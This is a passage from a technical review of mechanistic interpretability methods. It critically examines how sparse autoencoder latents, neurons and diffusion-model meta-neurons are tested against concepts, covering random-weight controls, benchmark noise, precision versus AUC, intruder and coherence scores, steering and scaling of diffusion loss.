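A different control randomises the host model and trains the SAE normally. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version redrew all the weights at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix. Another kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and redrew the rest. A third used Pythia's weights from before training.

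They also needed a case in which interpretation should fail, so they kept the trained model but replaced the input vector with fresh noise every time a token appeared. This gave the same word a different vector each time.

A language model explained 100 latents drawn at random from each SAE. It then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, scores overlapped between SAEs fitted to the trained model and SAEs fitted to versions with random weights, while the noise control stayed near chance. Among the smallest models, the versions with random weights scored lower than the trained ones.

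This is probably because random hosts preserve the identity of their input tokens. A random network still turns the word "dog" into similar vectors each time, and an SAE can assign a latent to them. That latent responds to one thing and is easy to explain, even though the host has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across tokens. It tended to concentrate on one or a few tokens at every depth in random hosts, but became more spread out in the later layers of trained hosts, as one would expect from more abstract features.

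Other studies have found differences between trained models and random ones. Heap and colleagues note that Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* found a clear difference in interpretability scores for one-layer transformers, and that an earlier study of transformers trained on chess games found much more meaningful structure in them than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its words are already sparse and meaningful.

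Testing units against labelled concepts only partly rules out random features. A host model with random weights has learned no facts about athletes, so a unit that picks out baseball players must reflect something the trained host learned, apart from what can be inferred from the names themselves. But a random host could do well on a task like recognising Python code, where a few tokens can reveal the answer. Running the 113 tasks on a random host would show which ones need a trained host.

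### How much a difference in scores means

Even with good controls, a small lead could be noise in the test. Chanin audited six SAEBench tests by rerunning them on the same SAE, comparing them with known true features, and tracking their scores as SAEs trained.

For the first check, he ran each test five times with different random seeds on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so any variation had to come from the test. If the standard deviation is s, two single runs need to differ by about 3.93s before we can be 95% confident that the difference is more than noise. The factor is large partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

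| Test | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Original probing test, k = 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original probing test, k = 5 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.004 | 0.016 |

By this standard, on the original test with one latent, the difference between 0.69 and 0.72 would be too small to trust from a single run of each SAE. On sae-probes, the same difference would be more than seven times the threshold.

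These thresholds cover only the randomness of testing. Training an SAE again from a different seed can change its score by more.

#### Checking scores against known features

A test can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, so for the second check Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known feature directions, with some features related as parent and child. He trained 35 SAEs of five types, each with 4,096 latents, on these activations. Because the true features were known, he could measure an SAE's quality by matching each latent's decoder direction to a true feature direction and averaging the cosine similarities.

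He then gave the SAEs probing tasks such as detecting whether feature 1,347 is active. When the probes used one latent, their scores ranked the SAEs in much the same order as the true quality measure did (Spearman correlation +0.70). For features too rare for an SAE of this size to be expected to learn, the correlation was +0.01, which is also what a sound test should give.

Some concepts match a combination of features instead of a single one. "The letter L", for example, might combine a feature for the capital with one for the lower case. When Chanin built tasks from such combinations, the correlation was +0.48 with one latent and +0.87 with 16. A single-latent score is less informative about an SAE when the concepts don't correspond to single features.

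A second quality measure more directly tests whether a unit matches a concept. It pairs each latent with the true feature that fits it best and computes an F1 score for whether the two are active on the same inputs. The single-latent probing score correlates with this measure at only +0.31. Chanin attributes this to the probe setting its own threshold, so that a latent is not penalized for being active too often at low values. This is the same gap between detection and exclusivity as before, but here the true features are known.

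Scores also saturate near the top, where they no longer distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on single features, though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The correlations may not hold for other data. Chanin repeated the 16-latent test on three variants of the artificial data, with five trained SAEs for each, and got correlations of +0.90, +1.00 and 0.00. He attributes the zero to an irregular relation between sparsity and true quality in that variant, but five SAEs per variant are too few to support firm conclusions.

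#### Following scores during training

For the third check, Chanin trained four quite different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them at 28 checkpoints. Probing scores rose during training, as expected. He then divided the spread between the four SAEs by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, between 5.4 and 6.6 for sae-probes, and 4.2 for the original test with one latent. It was only 1.8 for automated interpretability, so comparing the SAEs at a single checkpoint on that metric would often rank the wrong one first.

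Two other tests failed badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents most important to one class and checks whether probes for related classes survive. Spurious correlation removal deletes latents to stop a probe from relying on a misleading cue. With 500 latents removed, scores on both tests fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. With ten removed, a perfect artificial SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

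Researchers usually want to compare SAEs that differ in only one setting. Chanin trained four such variants of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. The choice of variant accounted for 27% of the variation in scores on sae-probes with one latent and 5% on the original test. On the original test, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variation, and a different variant scored highest with each seed.

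So sae-probes is the best of these tests, but it still measures small improvements poorly. Meta-neurons lead MLP neurons by about 0.05 AUC, which is many times larger than the noise from rerunning sae-probes, although that noise is measured in accuracy and the two searches choose units differently. Each published score comes from a single trained GLP, so it is unknown how much the score would change with another training run.

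### The missing control

Neither GLP paper tests an untrained diffusion model. An untrained GLP would have as many meta-neurons as a trained one, each computing a random nonlinear function of the activation, and some of them would overlap with concepts by chance.

A rough calculation suggests that chance could account for much of the trained GLP's higher score. The calculation treats the 2,048 residual coordinates of Llama 1B, the best of which has an AUC of 0.77, as random directions. When either sign counts, the best of 2,048 random directions overlaps with a concept by about 3.49 standard deviations, and the best of 196,608 by about 4.56, which is 31% more. If both classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a z-score of 0.74. Raising that by 31% gives 0.97, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.84 for the trained GLP.

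The same calculation for Llama 8B goes from 4,096 coordinates to 98,304 meta-neurons and predicts a score of 0.81. The trained GLP scores 0.87, so pool size explains much less of the result.

This is only an extrapolation. It treats 113 tasks as one and ignores the overlap between meta-neurons. Accounting for that overlap would lower the prediction. Luo and colleagues also find that probing scores rise as a GLP trains, which pool size can't explain. They saw no relation between the number of units and the score, but they base this on the comparison with SAEs, whose latents lose AUC to ties, so it doesn't show how a larger pool of dense random units would score.

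The control would take little compute, because it needs no training. It would keep the GLP's shape, noise level and search procedure, but replace its weights with random ones. The random weights should have the same scale as the trained ones, since Heap and colleagues found that, in Pythia, random weights at the trained scale behaved more like the trained model than the original starting weights did. Several random draws would show how much the result varies.

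If the untrained GLP scored about 0.83 on Llama 1B, the trained GLP's lead over residual coordinates would come mostly from having a large pool of mixtures to search. A score near 0.77 would show that training produces the better detectors. But training might help for a simple reason, such as teaching the GLP which coordinates tend to vary together. One could test this by training a GLP on artificial activations with the same averages and correlations as the real ones but no other structure, then probing it on the real ones.

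## Checking what else a unit responds to and what changing it does

A unit can beat all of these controls and still respond mostly to things other than the concept. Suppose a sample of text has 100,000 tokens, and the concept is present on 100 of them. A unit is active on 90 of those 100 tokens and on 900 of the other 99,900, always with the same value. For an on-or-off unit like this,

AUC = 0.5 + (share of positives that activate it − share of negatives that activate it)/2

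which here is 0.5 + (0.900 − 0.009)/2, or about 0.95. But the unit is active 990 times in total, and the concept is present in only 90 of those cases, or 9%.

The AUC would hardly change if the unit became much more selective. If it were active on only 90 of the negatives, half of its activations would involve the concept, but its AUC would rise by just 0.004.

The AUC also doesn't depend on what the 900 other activations are. If the concept is baseball, they could all be on text about softball and cricket, and the unit would have a sensible meaning slightly broader than the label. They could also be on a mixture of Korean text and HTTP requests. To find out, researchers have to look at what activates the unit.

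### Reading the strongest examples

The usual first step is to collect the inputs on which the unit's value is highest. Luo and colleagues did this for two meta-neurons of the Llama 8B GLP. They used about 16,000 web documents with a million tokens in total, and they show the top three documents for each meta-neuron.

The baseball meta-neuron has an AUC of 0.99 on the task of telling from an athlete's name whether the athlete plays baseball. Its top documents are about a player from Curaçao in the Major Leagues, a winning run in the ninth inning, and a baseball commissioner's views on steroid policy. These support the label "baseball" well, but they fit the task less closely because a commissioner isn't an athlete. The unit seems to respond to the sport in general.

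The evidence for the contradiction meta-neuron, which has an AUC of 0.74, is much weaker. Its top documents say that Henry Kissinger draws one lesson from the Vietnam War but the true lesson is another, that the city of Surat is known for polishing diamonds but has other attractions, and that yellow is a lovely colour but not as pollen on a driveway. Luo and colleagues describe these as expressions of disagreement, but only the first is one. The two statements about Surat are consistent, and all three documents contain a contrast introduced by "but".

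A unit for contrast could plausibly reach 0.74 on a contradiction task because contrast and contradiction overlap. One could check this with sentence pairs that contradict each other without "but", such as "The shop is open today. The shop is closed today", and with consistent pairs that contain "but".

Three documents out of 16,000 are weak evidence that a unit responds only to one concept, even when all three fit it. In the 9% example, the three strongest activations could easily all be among the 90 correct ones. The list also omits the low end of the meta-neuron's range.

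Checking a unit's top examples is more useful for finding a wrong label than for confirming a right one. Kantamneni and colleagues looked up the best single latents for their tasks and found that the one for whether a historical figure is male was active on references to women. It is a good detector because a low value suggests a man, but the concept it matches is the opposite of the label. Some of the other best latents seemed unrelated to the meaning of their task.

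### Explanations and intruders

Reading examples by hand is slow, so researchers often use automated interpretability instead. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B wrote each unit's description from 40 activating examples, four from each of ten ranges of activation strength. A model then tested the description on 50 activating examples, spread over the same ten ranges, and 50 non-activating ones.

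This kind of test can show that the unit with 9% precision is a poor match for the concept. If the description names only the concept, it fits about 9% of the activating examples and almost none of the non-activating ones, so a perfect judge would be right about 55% of the time, barely above chance. But the same description could score 100% if the activating examples all came from the top of the range, so the test needs to include weaker activations too.

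A high score doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic, because its description can list several unrelated concepts. For example, "academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests or Korean text" would describe the polysemantic neuron mentioned at the start very well.

Intruder detection tests a latent without using a description of it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), the evaluator sees five examples, four that activate the latent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. That example activates some other latent, so the evaluator can't recognise it just because it is bland. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.20.

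Polysemantic units can do surprisingly well here too. Suppose a latent responds equally often to two unrelated concepts, and the evaluator recognises both:

| Concepts among the four activating examples | How often | Chance of finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| All four from one concept | 1/8 | 1 |
| Three from one, one from the other | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two from each | 3/8 | 1 |

The average is 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.56 with three unrelated concepts. A latent would need at least four such concepts before its expected score fell below 0.5.

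That matters because *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, uses 0.5 as its bar and calls it deliberately conservative. The bar is demanding for showing that a latent has some recognisable pattern, but lenient for showing that it has only one.

Only 61 of the 141 latents met even the weaker standard of beating chance at the 5% level, which about seven would meet by luck. The researchers had also chosen fairly rare latents, after finding that almost none of the frequent ones were clearly interpretable, so the share for the whole SAE is probably lower.

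### Scores for coherence

Other scores measure how similar the inputs that activate a unit are to one another, without using a language model or an evaluator. Most of this work is on image models, where the units are SAE latents.

The MonoSemanticity score (MS), from 2025, uses a separate network, called an encoder, to turn each image into a vector. It averages the cosine similarity of all pairs of images, giving more weight to images that activate the latent strongly. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that the result depends heavily on the encoder. Two random images have an average similarity of 0.52 with CLIP as the encoder but only 0.07 with DINOv3. A latent that was active on random images would therefore look moderately coherent with CLIP and incoherent with DINOv3.

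Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, describes each image by the set of SAE latents active on it. For two images with sets A and B, the similarity is

|A ∩ B| / (|A ∩ B| + |A \ B| + |B \ A|)

which is the number of latents the images share divided by the number active on either. If one image activates latents for wings, beaks, feathers and sky, and another activates wings, beaks, feathers and trees, the similarity is 3/5. A latent's score is the average over pairs of images that activate it.

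The Tversky score and MS agree fairly well when DINOv3 is the encoder, with a correlation above 0.75 in most of the SAEs tested, but they disagree on some latents. For example, one latent's top images mixed islands with musical instruments, while another's mixed animals, textures, boats and food. The first latent had the higher Tversky score, at 0.12 against 0.05. MS was about 0.3 for both, but slightly higher for the second, more mixed latent.

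Both scores assume that a concept comes with a typical context. That is reasonable for wings, which usually appear with beaks and feathers. But a latent that was active on everything red and nothing else would score badly on both, because red things have little else in common.

Class purity uses labels instead. For one latent,

purity = activations on its most common class / all its activations

which is its precision for the class it fits best. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, report purity alongside MS for SAEs trained on three image models. These are averages for their ordinary TopK SAEs, with 32 active latents per image, on the ImageNet collection:

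| Image model | MS | Purity | Purity weighted by activation strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.220 | 0.290 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.285 | 0.358 |
| ViT | 0.346 | 0.244 | 0.417 |

The ViT latents come last on MS, second on purity and first on weighted purity, so which SAE has the most monosemantic latents depends on the score. For every model, purity is higher when strong activations count for more, so judging latents by their strongest examples makes them look purer than they are.

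But a latent can have low purity without being polysemantic. ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds, so a latent for dogs in general would have very low purity.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) measures how far apart a unit's values are on different classes in language models. Its separability score is 0 if the unit's values have the same distribution on every class and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. On a dataset of news topics, the average score was 0.366 for the coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's hidden state and 0.650 for the latents of an SAE with about 16,000 latents. SAE latents also scored higher on the other four datasets.

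On the Llama models, SAE latents had no higher single-unit AUCs than residual coordinates, in contrast to the separability result. The two comparisons use different host models, and the AUC comparison takes the best unit for each concept, while separability is averaged over all units. Fereidouni and colleagues also assign a separability score of 1 to any unit whose activations all fall in one class. A latent active on only one token in the whole dataset would therefore get a perfect score. A residual coordinate can't benefit in this way because it is almost never zero. Some of the SAE's advantage in separability may therefore come from rare latents.

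They also counted shared units directly, using the 80 units with the highest average value for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of these units were common to all four in the host and about 18% in the SAE. This is a clear improvement, but many SAE latents still respond strongly to all four.

### Matching latents to human labels

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, test SAEs for image models on bird photographs that people have labelled with attributes such as belly pattern, and on everyday scenes that people have labelled with the objects in them. They treat a latent as active whenever its value is above zero. For each label, they find the latent whose activity best predicts which images have that label, as measured by F1. Low precision reduces F1 heavily, unlike the AUC, so the unit with 9% precision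 has an F1 of only 0.17.

One-to-one matching scores were clearly higher for trained SAEs than for an untrained SAE or random activations. MS barely differed across the three, but it scores single latents, and Klotz and colleagues averaged it over the whole SAE.

The procedure also allows a label to match a small group of latents. It first picks the latent that best fits the label, removes the examples that latent covers, and then picks the latent that best fits the rest. The group counts as active if any member is active. Groups of up to three latents consistently performed better than single latents, but well below a classifier trained with labels on the full vectors.

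Klotz and colleagues' procedure for grouping latents helps when each latent covers different instances of the concept. It wouldn't help with their motivating example, "striped belly", which an SAE might divide into a latent for stripes and one for bellies. A group that is active on either would also include stripes that aren't on bellies and bellies that aren't striped.

A unit could match a concept because it responds to something that accompanies the concept. To test this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of photos that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain breast and the same bird with a spotted one. The latents matched to "spotted breast" should become active in the second photo. Among the SAEs they compared, those with better matches to the labels also tended to respond better to the edited bird photos. In the everyday scenes, where the edits removed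 an object, SAEs with better one-to-one matches tended to respond worse. A good statistical match therefore did not reliably predict whether a latent would change with the concept when nothing else changed.

### Why latents and concepts don't pair off

Splitting occurs when one concept becomes several latents. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an earlier example of a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger SAE instead had three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If each covered a different third of the base64 tokens and nothing else, each would have perfect precision but an AUC of only 0.67. The concept would look poorly represented even though the three latents together identify it exactly.

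Absorption, the problem with the pig and mammal latents, instead makes a general latent miss some inputs that fit its concept. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* gives the example of a latent for tokens that start with L, which may stay inactive on "lion". A small gap like this barely lowers the AUC and is hard to notice by examining the unit. A list of activating examples leaves out the misses, and a test of the latent's description would reveal the gap only if the non-activating examples happened to include "lion". Finding the gap requires collecting inputs that fit the description but don't activate the latent.

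A sparsity penalty can also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues describe data with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, with two active for a blue square. A larger one could use nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. This is sparser, but it replaces the latent for "blue" with separate latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. A person could easily name what each of the nine latents responds to, but those names wouldn't match the labels for colour or for shape.

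To see whether real latents are combinations like this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. They call it a meta-SAE and its units meta-latents. These are unrelated to the meta-neurons of a GLP. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bart, Michael and Patrick report that the original SAE for GPT-2 small had 49,152 latents, and that the meta-SAE described their directions with 2,304 meta-latents, using about four for each latent.

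A latent for references to Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, prominent figures, astronomical terms, Germany, electricity and energy, and words starting with a capital E. When a larger SAE split a latent into several, the new latents were often combinations of meta-latents too. For example, one SAE had a single latent for the word "talk", described by one meta-latent for speaking. An SAE twice as large had seven latents in its place, and most of them combined the speaking meta-latent with others, such as one for verbs used as nouns.

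So a latent can be monosemantic without being a basic building block, though Bart and colleagues don't claim to have found the true building blocks. Breaking latents down into meta-latents leaves some error, and the most common meta-latent, active on 2% of latents, has no clear meaning. Comparing the Einstein latent with the latents of a much smaller SAE gave a similar list of components. Whether "Einstein" or "German scientist" is the better unit depends on what someone wants to explain, and anyone who tests units against labels has already made that choice by picking the labels.

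Some concepts don't fit into one number at all. Leask and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cluster of GPT-2's SAE latents reconstructed the days of the week as a cycle. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a circle, and a unit reads off the direction of Monday:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

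With a threshold of 0.8, this unit detects Monday perfectly, and six others like it could detect the other days. All seven would pass a single-unit probe. But no one unit's value is enough to identify every day. In this unit, Tuesday and Sunday have the same value, as do Wednesday and Saturday. Specifying a day's position on the circle takes two numbers. Even the simplest calculation with days needs both, because moving forward three days rotates the circle and changes both coordinates. A researcher who found seven good detectors could miss the structure that the host uses.

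### Whether the best detector is the best control

The tests described so far don't change the unit, so they can't show that it controls what the host does. Changing a unit while the host runs is called steering, or clamping if researchers fix the unit's value.

Hinjos and Urcelay's zinc-finger latent, with an F1 of 0.907, is the clearest case of a strong detector that failed to produce its concept. They clamped it at up to eight times the highest value it reaches on real proteins. Each attempt started from a short random sequence, and the host rewrote every position with the clamp on. They repeated this 100 times and kept the version on which the latent was most active. They produced 1,600 sequences with the clamp on, half of them with a GLP correcting the clamped activations, and none contained a complete zinc finger.

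The clamp did raise a looser measure, the share of sequences with at least some resemblance to a zinc finger, from 65% to between 77% and 91%. But that measure means little, because 65% of nearly random sequences already passed it. Hinjos and Urcelay attribute a similar shift on a continuous version of the score to extra histidine, one of the two amino acids that hold the zinc.

The clamp may have failed because it applies the same push at every position. That can change how common each amino acid is, but a zinc finger needs two cysteines and two histidines in the right places relative to one another. Clamping did work for helices, which depend mostly on nearby amino acids, raising the average share of each chain in a helix from 0.54 to 0.73. So the failure may have more to do with zinc fingers and how the clamp was applied than with the choice of latent. Hinjos and Urcelay didn't clamp other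 latents for zinc fingers, so their result shows that a latent can be good at detecting a feature but poor at producing it, not that a worse detector would have done better.

Evidence from language models comes closer to that second claim. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave SAE latents in two Gemma-2 models an input score and an output score. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most directly. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest activations that fall on those tokens. For the output score, they boosted the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the top-ranked of those tokens became.

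Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers, and output scores were high in late ones. A latent for "primary" in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero, and boosting it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and moderate boosting produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

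The "hair" latent could still detect something despite its input score of zero. It could be active just before the word, on texts where "hair" is likely to come next, and might then score highly on a probe with the right labels. So the study shows that a latent's strongest tokens are a poor guide to its effect, but it doesn't directly compare steering with AUC.

Arad and colleagues then removed latents with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a steering benchmark that combines how well the text expresses the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows instructions:

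| SAE steering in Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| AxBench's own result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper's claim of a two- to threefold gain is right relative to AxBench's figures. Relative to the paper's own unfiltered result, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 in layer 20 and only 1.2 in layer 31. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed, so it isn't directly comparable with averages for methods tested on every concept. Still, filtering out random latents gave no such improvement in the paper's other steering tests, so the output score does seem to carry useful information.

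Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, studied steering with many latents at once. Researchers commonly choose these latents by the same gap in average value that sparse probing uses for its shortlist. Liu and colleagues kept the top 50 latents and added 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some of the 32 mixtures they tried steered better than the top 100. This result alone is weak evidence, since the best of 32 noisy results will often beat a single one.

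They got a stronger result by replacing some of the selected latents with lower-ranked ones whose decoder directions are similar to a high-ranking latent's. This raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and selection method, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points. They attribute the gains to splitting, where several latents each represent a piece of one concept. The pieces can steer about equally well even if some are rarely active and so have small gaps. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) describes another remedy, which picks latents using gradients from the host's output as well as input activations, on the grounds that input activations alone don't identify the latents that drive the output.

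Whether a unit responds to a single concept matters most when the goal is to suppress a concept rather than produce it. Fereidouni and colleagues compared erasing concepts through SAE latents with erasing them through the host model's own coordinates. When they set the relevant units to zero, the SAE did better in 19 of 40 comparisons. When they instead reduced each value according to how likely it was to come from the target concept, the SAE did better in 38 of 40. If a unit responds to sport and business at different strengths, setting it to zero to erase sport also harms business, but reducing it only when its value is in the range typical of sport can limit that harm.

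Steering with a latent might also fail because it produces an activation unlike any the host normally computes. Luo and colleagues steered Llama 8B with 500 random SAE latents, then corrected the changed activations with a GLP. They added noise to each activation and removed it in 20 steps, which moves the activation back towards realistic values. At the same fluency, text generated from the corrected activations matched the latents' descriptions better. Some failures therefore come from the steering method and don't show that a latent detects one thing and does another.

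### Clamping a meta-neuron

In that experiment, the GLP corrected a change made elsewhere. Clamping one of the GLP's own meta-neurons would test more directly whether that unit controls a concept. This is harder than clamping a neuron in the host, because a meta-neuron affects the host only when the GLP's output replaces the host's activation.

To test what changing a meta-neuron does, a researcher could take the host's activation for a token, standardise it, mix in noise, and run the GLP's noise removal with the meta-neuron fixed at a chosen value in every step. They would then reverse the standardisation, replace the original activation with the result, and let the host continue. They would repeat this for each token the host generates.

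The starting noise level limits how much the clamp can change the activation. Each step moves the activation by the predicted velocity times the step size. If clamping changes the velocity by a constant amount Δu, and we ignore the effect of each step on the next, the final activation changes by −t × Δu, where t is the starting noise level. Starting from t = 0.1, as in the comparison between kinds of unit, therefore gives a fifth of the change that t = 0.5 would. However, a higher t also erases more of the original text's meaning.

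The experiment would need a run with the same noise and no clamp, because a GLP's correction can change the output by itself. In the protein study, it made both hydrophilic and hydrophobic sequences more hydrophobic with no steering. It also raised the share of helix from 0.54 to 0.77 before any clamping. Without the unclamped run, a researcher could easily credit the meta-neuron with a change that the GLP makes anyway. Clamping randomly chosen meta-neurons by a similar amount would show whether the effect is specific to the unit.

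Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Hinjos and Urcelay propose it as future work and expect a change made inside the noise-removal process to be realistic by construction. That isn't guaranteed, because holding one unit of a GLP fixed alters the network that learned what realistic activations look like. A strong enough clamp could push its output as far from normal as ordinary steering does.

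## Testing whether units improve as a diffusion model fits better

According to Luo and colleagues, a GLP's units match concepts better as the GLP fits its data better. If so, researchers could use the training loss to track this improvement without labelling anything. A clean test would compare GLPs that differ in how well they fit their data but in nothing else that affects their best unit's score, which the published experiments don't quite do.

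### Three measures of fit

The most direct measure of fit is the diffusion loss, the mean squared error of the predicted velocity. A network that always predicted zero would have a loss of 2, because each coordinate of the target is the difference between two independent numbers, each with a variance of 1. A network that modeled each coordinate as an independent Gaussian would have an average loss of π/2, about 1.57, across all noise levels.

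Knowing which coordinates vary together lowers the loss further. The best that a purely linear prediction can do at every noise level is

(π/2) × average standard deviation along the principal axes

where the principal axes are the uncorrelated directions of variation. For example, two standardised coordinates with a correlation of 0.8 have standard deviations of 1.34 and 0.45 along these axes, so the loss is 1.40. A loss below this benchmark means that the GLP has learned something beyond averages and correlations. Anyone can calculate the benchmark from the activations alone, and it would show how much of a fall in loss reflects structure that a much simpler method could capture.

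The second measure, the Fréchet distance, compares a sample of real activations with a sample that the GLP generates from pure noise. With one coordinate, it is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and generated ones have 0.1 and 0.8, the distance is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With many coordinates, it also compares the correlations between them.

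For Llama 1B, the distance fell from 0.68 for the GLP with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.53 for the one with 3.3 billion. Two samples of real activations also differ slightly, which sets a floor of 0.22. The excess over this floor fell by about a third, from 0.46 to 0.31.

The Fréchet distance compares only averages and correlations. A bell curve with the right values for both would reach the lowest possible distance, even though it would contain nothing about baseball or French. The distance also depends on how many steps the GLP takes to remove the noise. Hinjos and Urcelay found that with few steps the distance mostly reflects errors from the step size, so they used 1,000 steps to measure it, compared with 20 for steering.

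The third measure is the harm to the host, meaning the rise in its prediction loss. Researchers add noise to a real activation, have the GLP remove it, and put the result back into the host in place of the original. If the host's loss on a text rises from 2.50 to 2.58, the harm is 0.08. Usefully, this measure ignores errors that don't affect the host's predictions. But it depends on how much noise researchers add, since even a poor GLP will return an activation almost intact if they added very little. Two GLPs can therefore be compared only at the same starting noise level.

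Both GLP papers also plot generated and real activations along the first two principal components, where the two look much alike. SAE reconstructions pass this check too, so the comparison is too coarse to rank good models.

### How the loss falls with compute

Luo and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their Llama 1B runs:

L(C) = 0.52 + 435.1 × C^(−0.169)

Here L is the diffusion loss and C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 0.52 is an estimate of the value the loss would approach with unlimited compute. It isn't zero because even a perfect GLP can't recover an activation exactly from a noisy vector.

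At 10^17 operations, the second term is 0.58 and the loss is about 1.10. Multiplying compute by 60 halves that term, because 60^(−0.169) is 0.50:

| Operations | Gap to the floor | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.58 | 1.10 |
| 6 × 10^18 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 3.6 × 10^20 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per training example. By that estimate, training the largest GLP on all one billion activations takes about 2 × 10^19 operations, for which the law gives a loss of 0.76. The smallest takes about 3 × 10^18, for a loss of 0.85. The last row of the table is therefore well beyond the largest run. Halving the remaining gap would lengthen a run like the longest one from 5.6 days to about 11 months on the same single GPU.

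The floor of 0.52 is also an extrapolation. If the true floor were somewhat higher or lower, a different exponent could fit the observed losses almost as well.

### Single-unit scores rise as the loss falls

Luo and colleagues scored checkpoints of their Llama 1B GLPs of different depths on the 113 tasks. The average AUC of the best meta-neuron rose with compute and increased roughly linearly as the loss fell. None of the curves levelled off in the range tested.

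That is the main evidence for the claim that units "increasingly isolate concepts". The paper's project page more modestly calls the loss "a reasonable proxy" for how well a GLP will do at probing and steering.

If the scores keep following the straight line, they must level off eventually, because the loss does. For example, if the AUC were 0.70 at a loss of 1.10 and 0.76 at a loss of 0.81 (the AUCs are invented), another 60-fold increase in compute would raise it to 0.79, and it could never exceed 0.82, the line's value at the loss floor. So the lack of a plateau so far doesn't imply that enough compute would give every concept its own unit.

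Steering also improved as the loss fell. Luo and colleagues pushed the host towards positive sentiment, corrected its activations with each GLP checkpoint, and had a language model grade how positive and how fluent the text was. This improvement makes sense because steering uses the GLP's output, and the loss measures how accurate that output is. But meta-neurons are intermediate results that the loss doesn't measure directly, so the steering trend adds little support for the trend in units.

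### The trend is clearest with noisy inputs

The relation between loss and AUC was cleaner when the input was half noise (t = 0.5) than when it was a tenth noise (t = 0.1). Luo and colleagues say this is because noisier inputs are harder for a GLP to process.

A short calculation shows why they are harder. If a network treats every coordinate separately, the lowest loss it can reach by linear prediction at noise level t is

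1/((1 − t)² + t²)

At t = 0.1 this error is 1.22, well below the 2 that comes from always predicting zero. At t = 0.5 it is exactly 2, so with half noise, a coordinate's value is no help in linearly predicting its velocity. Nearly everything the GLP gets right must come from relationships between coordinates, which is also where most concepts are likely to be.

The choice of noise level affects what a rising AUC means. At t = 0.5, a unit's AUC can rise just because the GLP has become better at recovering a concept from noise. Someone studying the host model has the clean activation and doesn't need this recovery step. Choosing the noise level where the trend looked best also probably makes the relation between fit and AUC look more consistent than it would at a level chosen in advance.

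The AUC of dense probes also increased with compute, again more cleanly at t = 0.5. So as a GLP improves, concepts become easier to read from its units as a group. The best single unit could improve for that reason alone, without the concept becoming more concentrated in that unit.

Suppose the dense AUC rises from 0.80 to 0.88 over training, while the single-unit AUC rises from 0.70 to 0.78. A single unit still falls 0.10 short of the full set. If the single-unit AUC rose to 0.84 instead, the shortfall would shrink to 0.04, which would be much better evidence that the GLP increasingly isolates concepts. Plotting this shortfall against the loss would test that claim more directly than plotting single-unit scores. At t = 0.1, the largest GLP does have a smaller shortfall than the host's own units, but that single comparison doesn't show a trend across GLPs.

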